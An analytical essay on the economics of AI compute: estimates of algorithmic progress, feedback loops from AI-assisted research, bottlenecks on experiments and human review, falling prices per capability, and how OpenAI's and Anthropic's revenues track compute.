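The gap between 3-fold and 10-fold yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency compounds quickly. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. Over that time, algorithms would have become about 700 times as efficient at the 3-fold rate and a million times as efficient at the 10-fold rate. Ho finds a million-fold gain hard to explain by differences in design, since both models are transformers with broadly similar parts.

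Small samples cause much of the spread in estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with perhaps a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that one-month gain to a full year gives 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. Estimates also depend on the level of capability used as the threshold. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that this choice can change estimates for image recognition about tenfold, because even early models pass an easy threshold as budgets grow.

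Statistical models use more of the data, but they need assumptions. Ho's 2024 study assumed that all laboratories had equally good algorithms at any given date. If the laboratories with the most compute also had the best algorithms, the model can't separate the two advantages. Ho acknowledges that correcting for this could make estimated growth as much as nine times slower.

Compute figures also tend to leave out the compute used to make training data. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, but only because BERT already existed. In a study that compares the two models, this appears as a thirtyfold gain in efficiency. Ho suspects that better data, including text written by larger models, accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

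His best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The lowest estimate in the table covers only the text-prediction stage of training, so the figure for the whole process could plausibly be higher. But no study has good data on the compute used for post-training, and scores on benchmarks that developers train for would exaggerate the gains.

### The return through experiments

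Final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Most of the rest went to experiments. Developers need large experiments because small ones can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

Whitfill and colleagues describe the pace of discovery with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

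dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, and λ measures how much discovery speeds up when E increases. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is positive and E stays fixed, percentage gains get slower over time.

1. Multiply both sides by βA^(β−1). The left side becomes the growth of A^β per year, and the right side becomes proportional to E^λ.
2. If E stays constant for a long time t, A^β is therefore proportional to E^λ × t.
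3. At any given late date, A is proportional to E^(λ/β).

λ/β is the long-run elasticity of algorithmic efficiency with respect to experimental compute. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate it at about 0.95 for OpenAI. At that value, a laboratory that permanently had twice as much compute for experiments would eventually have algorithms about 1.9 times as efficient.

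In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the time horizon's elasticity with respect to effective compute is about 0.45. If a developer increases training and experimental compute by the same factor, and experiments are the only input to research, the total elasticity is

0.454 × (1 + 0.95) = 0.89

Research also needs people. Ho and Whitfill estimate that researchers supply about two thirds of the input at OpenAI. If the number of researchers stays the same while compute grows, the elasticity is

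0.454 × (1 + 0.95 × 0.33) = 0.60

| What the developer increases | Elasticity of the horizon | Effect of 2 times the compute | Effect of 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, with algorithms fixed | 0.45 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| All compute, with the same researchers | 0.60 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| All compute, if experiments are the only input | 0.89 | 1.8 | 7.7 |

The indirect return is large, but the total is still below 1. For the total to exceed 1, λ/β would have to be above 1.2 if experiments are the only input, or above about 3.6 if researchers supply two thirds of the input. If λ/β stayed at 0.95, the direct elasticity would have to rise from 0.45 to at least 0.51 in the first case or 0.76 in the second.

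A λ/β of 1.2 is well within the range of the evidence. When growth is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (A) divided by that of experimental compute (E). If experimental compute grows 4.17-fold a year, as training compute has, λ/β exceeds 1.2 whenever algorithmic efficiency grows more than about 5.6-fold a year. The estimates of 3-fold and 3.5-fold are below that threshold, and those from 6-fold to 20-fold are above it. But this calculation attributes to experiments everything that researchers and better data contributed, so it probably overstates hardware's contribution.

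Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate relies on unreliable data. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used changes in relative prices to test whether laboratories can replace researchers with compute and vice versa, but the results were inconclusive.

### Algorithms that gain more at larger scale

Calculations of effective compute treat a better algorithm as a fixed multiplier, the same for a student's small training run as for OpenAI's largest. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training an old and a new design at several sizes. The old design was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. The new one was the transformer, which can look directly at all the earlier tokens and underlies nearly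 all current language models.

They first removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer and found that most had cut training compute by less than half. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. The improvements evidently overlap, so treating them as independent exaggerates progress.

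The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. But the tested improvements to transformers since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size.

Such a growing gap appears whenever one design has a steeper scaling law.

1. Suppose the old design's loss above the floor falls as C^(−a) and the new one's as C^(−b), where b is larger than a.
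2. To match a new model trained with compute C, the old design needs compute proportional to C^(b/a).
3. The efficiency gain is the ratio of the two, so it grows as C^(b/a − 1), even if nobody improves either design.

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the gain over the LSTM rises 63% a year when training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, which implies an elasticity (b/a) of about 1.35. Returns to hardware are therefore super-linear when measured in LSTM compute, with each doubling equivalent to 2.5 times as much. But the models in this calculation are sparse transformers, which are always about twice as efficient as ordinary ones, so their elasticity is exactly 1 when measured in ordinary transformer compute.

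So the 1.35 mostly reflects how badly LSTMs scale. Adding it to the elasticity of 0.45 would count the steeper slope twice, because Whitfill and colleagues measured that elasticity on transformers and it already includes the slope.

Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, about 10²² FLOP, gives a 352-fold gain in training efficiency from the switch to transformers. Replacing Kaplan's recipe for model size and training text with Hoffmann's multiplied that by 3.7, and all other changes multiplied it by another 2.6. The total gain since 2012 is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP it is only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of Moore's law. Most of the measured progress came from two changes whose benefits appear only at large compute budgets.

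Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar view from a literature review and tests on a model with 165 million weights. Three improvements that help at any size together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5, while the transformer reduced it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances like the transformer account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain. Another example is multi-query attention, which shrinks the key-value cache. It did almost nothing for small models in 2019 but became important once memory limited large ones.

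Neither study settles the matter. Josephson classified advances mainly from the literature, without testing each at several scales. Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so their figures for 2023 extrapolate the trend by about five orders of magnitude. An earlier version of their paper, which Epoch AI quotes, put the gain at over 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP. The larger scale explains only about a factor of two of the difference between that figure and 3,360. Ho points out that models improved in the year before his post without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain more easily than scale can.

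If scale-dependence is as strong as these studies suggest, a halt in compute growth would also halt much of the measured progress in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, capability = T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. While A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing, but doubling compute quadruples capability.

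They also reply that growing compute may have led researchers to algorithms that work best at large scale and given them little reason to look for others. If compute were fixed, researchers would look for methods that suit smaller runs, as university groups already do.

### AI systems that do the research

AI systems could also supply the work that human researchers do now. Better algorithms would make the systems more capable, and more capable systems would find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. The condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

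1. the return to research, meaning how much algorithmic efficiency eventually rises for each 1% more research effort (λ/β again, but for all research inputs together);
2. how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
3. how much more capable AI becomes when algorithmic efficiency rises.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third number, they find the ECI rises about 15 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. The condition then requires each extra ECI point to raise research effort by 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

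The actual figure is probably lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The paper calls the fourfold figure "very likely to be an overestimate", but also says the gain per point is probably rising.

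The 15% threshold is uncertain. The earlier comparison of model sizes within the Llama families gave 8 to 15 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, so Cunningham and colleagues' figure is at the top of that range. Their tripling of algorithmic efficiency is at the bottom of the published estimates. The table varies both figures, with research effort still tripling each year.

| Algorithmic efficiency per year | ECI points per tenfold compute | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
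|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15 | 15% |
| 3-fold | 8 | 29% |
| 10-fold | 15 | 7% |
| 10-fold | 8 | 14% |

If Ho's guess of 10-fold is right and the ECI responds strongly to compute, even the 9% would be enough. But if part of the 10-fold came from larger training runs, research effort accounts for less of it and the thresholds rise.

Even a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself increases the returns to hardware. If a 1% gain in efficiency leads, through better AI researchers, to a further gain of g%, the successive rounds add up to a total gain of 1/(1 − g)%. At 9% per ECI point, g is about 0.56, which would raise the horizon's elasticity with respect to compute from 0.60 to 1.4.

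If AI speeds up only the two thirds of the research input that people supply, g falls to 0.38 and the elasticity to 0.96. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling of productivity would give an elasticity of only 0.74. These estimates are very rough because they combine two measures of capability and assume constant elasticities. But they suggest that returns to hardware could become super-linear before the loop can sustain itself.

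### Waiting for experiments

An unlimited supply of AI researchers would still need compute to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection with a formula that economists use for factories:

speed of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is compute and L is the amount of thinking by people and AI systems, with both set to 1 today. If ρ is negative, the two inputs complement each other. As L grows without limit while K stays at 1, the L term shrinks to zero and the speed approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ).

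| ρ | Highest speed of progress with today's compute |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | about 1,000 times |
| 0 | No limit |

Estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, and one for American manufacturing is −0.4. With values like these, the ceiling is usually low, and progress would slow again as ideas got harder to find.

Forethought replies that these estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while AI could multiply research labour by many powers of ten. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. The best reply is that research needs experiments, and experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If efficiency doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many tests at a given level of capability on the same chips.

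A sceptic can answer that only tests near the size of the largest models count. But Forethought notes that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past decade, even though such tests became scarcer because training runs grew faster than the world's stock of chips. Josephson thinks this overlooks how much "small" experiments have grown. A test on a few hundred H100s is small next to a frontier run but still large enough to reveal many compute-dependent advances.

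The two sides' estimates, which are personal judgements, are closer than their arguments suggest. Forethought gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute will at some point rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Ho, who expects strong bottlenecks, gives about a 15% chance of that much software progress in a year.

### Evidence from 2026

AI laboratories report using AI much more for research. *When AI builds itself* describes how Anthropic's staff went from copying short snippets out of chatbots to letting agents write entire files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic says that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from under 5% before Claude Code, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from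 50% for the 2025 Claude models.

OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A company chart described on Willison's software blog (2026) shows the median researcher's spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 a day in late August.

All these figures are self-reported, and most measure activity rather than research progress. Writing eight times as much code doesn't mean doing eight times as much research. Spending on agents is an input, though a company is unlikely to pay more for them without expecting results. METR's finding of faster-rising benchmark scores at Anthropic is closer to the evidence the condition requires, but the role of AI assistance is unverified.

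METR has also tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible. Contributors, most of them human, had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, or about 4% a step on average. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, though this estimate is very uncertain. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each. The models found some gains cheaply at first, but Cunningham and colleagues report that performance roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars a run.

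*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an existing AI agent to a robot that picks only the low apples. More spending on the same agent soon adds little, because the remaining improvements are too hard for it to find. A more capable model could find harder ones, so the result is stronger evidence against progress from running existing agents for longer than against progress from better agents.

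AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even a perfect algorithm for that stage would at most double overall efficiency, so progress would speed up briefly and then stall. Improvements to architecture may be harder to automate than improvements to code, because testing them takes longer and costs more. A July note for METR (2026), which shares two authors with the economics paper, concludes that the evidence for any such bottleneck isn't overwhelming and that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

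Even then, each turn of the loop takes time, and Ord shows that capability can't go to infinity at a finite date unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. A loop that includes a training run of several months is far from meeting that condition, although agents that improve the software around a finished model could complete a turn much sooner.

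## Running more copies, and what the output is worth

A developer can use new hardware without training anything, by running more copies of an existing model or running each copy faster. This produces more work without making the model more capable. The value of that work depends on how reliable it is, who else sells it, and whether people can turn it into something finished.

### More copies

When a job consists of separate pieces, output rises in proportion to hardware, an elasticity of 1, until there are no pieces left to do. If a thousand chips translate a million documents a day, two thousand chips translate two million, because no document depends on another.

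A single project is different, because some steps have to wait for others. Suppose N copies can share a fraction p of the work, while the rest has to happen in order. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl presented in 1967, says that the project then finishes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Suppose one AI agent would need ten weeks to build a program. It would spend eight weeks writing and testing independent parts, and two weeks on design decisions and final assembly, which can't be divided among copies. The fraction of the work that can be divided, p, is therefore 0.8.

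| Copies | Weeks to finish | Speed-up | Elasticity at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.7 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 2.08 | 4.8 | 0.04 |

The elasticity equals the share of the remaining time spent on divisible work, so it falls as more copies shorten that work. The program takes at least two weeks, however many copies run.

Coordination further reduces the gain from adding copies. If each copy added 0.02 weeks (about three hours) of reading the others' work and settling conflicts, the fastest team would have 20 copies and take 2.8 weeks. A hundred copies would take 4.1 weeks, the same as four copies.

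Amdahl's law limits how soon one project can finish, but not how many projects a company can run. A company with a hundred programs to build could give each one to a different copy and have them all in ten weeks. Companies with more hardware also tend to take on bigger projects, where the work that can be split among copies may grow while the rest stays the same.

### Faster copies

A faster copy also shortens the steps that have to happen in order, which is one reason Yudkowsky expects higher returns from faster minds than from additional ones. But according to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), a "Fast mode" that runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times as fast doubles the price. If that price applies to each token, keeping the fast version busy costs five times as much per hour. The same money would buy five ordinary copies, which would do twice as much separable work as the fast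 one. If the price reflects the hardware used, the elasticity of speed is at most log 2.5 / log 5, or 0.57. In the ten-week example, one fast copy would finish in four weeks if it never had to wait for people.

Better software can also get more work out of the same chips and the same model. OpenAI reports that changes to its serving software, made with GPT-5.6 Sol's help, cut the cost of running its models by 20%, so a fixed budget buys 25% more work. The company also reports that better handling of the model's earlier reasoning raised its score on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

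### When a small gain is worth a lot

Customers want finished tasks, and someone usually has to check the output and try again after a failure. The average cost of one success is therefore

(price per attempt + cost of checking) / success rate

If checking each attempt costs $5, a model that charges $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $12 per success. One that charges $4 and succeeds 90% of the time costs $10, so the more expensive model is the better buy. OpenAI makes this argument to its customers. It has an obvious interest in selling its more expensive models, but the argument holds whenever checking is expensive. If checking were free, the cheaper model would be the better buy, at $2 per success against $4.44.

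The example also shows why ability can be worth nothing until it passes some level. If a person would do the task for $11, the cheap model saves nothing and the better one saves $1. Raising the better model's success rate from 90% to 99% would nearly double the saving, to $1.91, and raising it to 100% would add another nine cents.

A small lead can also attract a large share of customers, because switching between models is often easy. OpenAI's share of business spending relative to Anthropic's rose from about 20% in January 2026 to nearly 60% in the weeks after GPT-6 came out, then fell back to the mid-30s. These figures come from Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal chart based on OpenRouter data. OpenRouter lets developers switch models easily, and most businesses probably switch more slowly than its users do.

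If the pattern is real, a modest improvement can be worth billions of dollars to the company that makes it, though much of that is revenue taken from a rival. When every developer doubles its compute and none pulls ahead, none gains revenue this way, so the return to one company overstates the return to the industry.

### The falling price of a given ability

Competition and better algorithms quickly reduce what a developer can charge for the same ability. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly prices fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated the cost of running each model on a whole test by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest available price per token. This total includes the cost of newer models' long reasoning, which the price per token alone doesn't reflect. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given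 score fell, leaving out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

| Test | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Due to hardware | Due to algorithms | Due to competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4–11.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Practice AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3–25.9 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7–32 | | | |

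The last three columns multiply to the total. To separate them, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which sell for little more than they cost to run because anyone can run them. Prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year. Dividing by the improvement in chips leaves a factor of about three, which the researchers attribute to algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data. Prices for closed models fell faster, presumably because their makers accepted thinner margins. The software test included too few models to separate the factors, and its interval includes the possibility that prices did not fall.

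Each year, a customer with a fixed budget can run roughly five to ten times as many copies of an AI with a given ability as the year before. Better chips contribute a factor of only 1.4 to that increase. Most of the benefit soon passes to customers, and a developer that kept selling the same ability would have to sell five to ten times as much of it each year to keep its revenue steady.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best model on each test rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This can happen even while prices fall. Gundlach and colleagues explain that if prices fall tenfold but a slightly higher score takes a hundred times as much computation, the record score costs ten times as much as before.

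Part of the progress on tests therefore comes from spending more per question. On GPQA Diamond, the odds of a right answer rose 3.7-fold a year among the models in the main sample, but only about 2-fold at constant cost. The paper concludes that about half of the progress is associated with higher spending. That share is uncertain, because adjusting for cost made no difference among the seven models that set records, and the paper finds a much smaller effect on the other two tests.

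### Much more code, slightly more software

A cheap and capable model can still add little if the next stage of the work can't keep up. The best evidence comes from programming. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, from 2022 to 2026. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared their output 21 to 30 weeks later.

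The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes before they become part of the main program.

| Measure | Output after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
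| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

AI tools tend to write longer code for the same job, which exaggerates this contrast. But the gains also shrink between commits and releases, where code length matters much less. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the work that people still do at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to ship.

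The study estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. This corresponds to a ρ of −3 in the factory formula from the discussion of research bottlenecks. With equal weights on the two inputs, even unlimited AI output would raise the final product by only 26%. The study's model has several stages and different weights, so this figure only illustrates how severe such a bottleneck can be.

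People might adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To check, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Commits rose 23% after people adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, far less than the 109% for agents that work alongside the developer. The result for releases is less certain. Users of Claude Code released 29% more, but the estimates for two competing agents were close to zero, and the researchers think Claude Code's users may have been more skilled to begin with.

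More new apps have appeared in the large app stores since mid-2025, yet total use of apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have helped more.

The bottleneck could ease as AI takes over later stages. Agents that work alone raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%, because they can prepare a whole pull request themselves. Better models also help. Claude Code's effect on its early users' commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5.

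According to Anthropic's figures, reported in Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the company's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Revenue per employee rose 4.7-fold in a year, from $1.4 million to $6.6 million. The periods differ, and revenue depends on much more than the company's own code, so we can't calculate from these figures how much extra code raises revenue.

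### Revenue against compute

Altman's argument for ever larger investment depends on the value of intelligence rising faster than the resources behind it. Revenue is a rough test of this. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, gave the company's computing capacity in gigawatts beside its annualised revenue and claimed that revenue "directly tracks available compute". The table adds Anthropic's figures, mostly from its prospectus as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

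| Company and period | Compute | Revenue | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2024 | 0.2 to 0.6 GW | $2 billion to $6 billion | 1.0 |
| OpenAI, 2024 to 2025 | 0.6 to 1.9 GW | $6 billion to over $20 billion | 1.04 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion | $1.16 billion to $16.29 billion | 2.0 |
| Anthropic, second to third quarter of 2026 | about $5.5 billion to nearly $10 billion | $11.5 billion to $17 billion | about 0.7 |

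Over two years, OpenAI's revenue grew almost exactly in proportion to its capacity in gigawatts. Rounding in the 0.2-gigawatt figure alone could put the elasticity anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. Chips also do more work per watt each year. If speed per watt doubles every three to four years, OpenAI's capacity measured in operations per second grew 13- to 15-fold while its revenue grew 10-fold, which gives an elasticity of 0.85 to 0.9.

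If value were super-exponential in intelligence, and intelligence were the logarithm of compute, the elasticity should rise as compute grows. The change from 1.0 to 1.04 is well within the rounding error. Two intervals can't rule out a slow rise, but they don't support Altman's claim. Selling more copies of an unchanged model at a constant price would also have produced an elasticity of 1. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, so something must have offset the extra value, most likely lower prices, free use, and compute used for research.

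The figures don't show that compute caused the revenue either. Any two quantities that both triple every year have an elasticity of 1, whether or not one causes the other. Friar believes more compute would have brought in customers faster, but she also says revenue pays for the next round of compute.

Timing can explain the apparently super-linear returns in Anthropic's first row. The company orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so when demand surged in 2026 it couldn't add capacity as fast, and it earned more from the machines it already had. Revenue rose 14-fold while the cost of serving customers rose only 2.3-fold. When new capacity arrived in the next quarter, revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to about $1.70, and the elasticity went from well above 1 to well below it. At least two thirds of the compute in the first half of 2026 also went to training, research and internal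 use, which can only produce returns later.

Friar's figures end in 2025. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's projections. That revenue is at most 2.5 times the 2025 figure. If OpenAI's compute tripled over the same period, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly growth in its spending, the elasticity would be at most about 0.8.

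### What revenue leaves out and mixes in

Revenue is a poor measure of the value Altman had in mind. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that about 100 million people, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for it. OpenAI earns little from the other 91.5% beyond some advertising revenue, however much they benefit from ChatGPT. Paying customers may also gain far more than they pay.

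A price cut can raise or lower revenue. In July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80%, so customers would have to use it five times as much for its revenue to stay the same. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* nevertheless lists aggressive price cuts among the reasons for the company's recovery that quarter.

Investors cover part of the cost as well. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on that $10 billion of revenue, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Much of that spending presumably went to research, so the loss doesn't show that OpenAI sells each answer below cost. But customers might buy less if OpenAI's prices had to cover all of its costs.

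AI companies define revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026). An earlier report put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion instead of $50 billion, which Freedom Bunker attributes to the inclusion of partners' gross sales.

Adoption may be the largest of these influences. *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* (Estrada, 2026) reports that in January Friar spoke of a "mismatch" between what AI can do and the value companies capture from it. If she is right, revenue could keep growing for years as companies learn to use the models they already have, and a calculation like the one above would wrongly count that growth as a result of new hardware.
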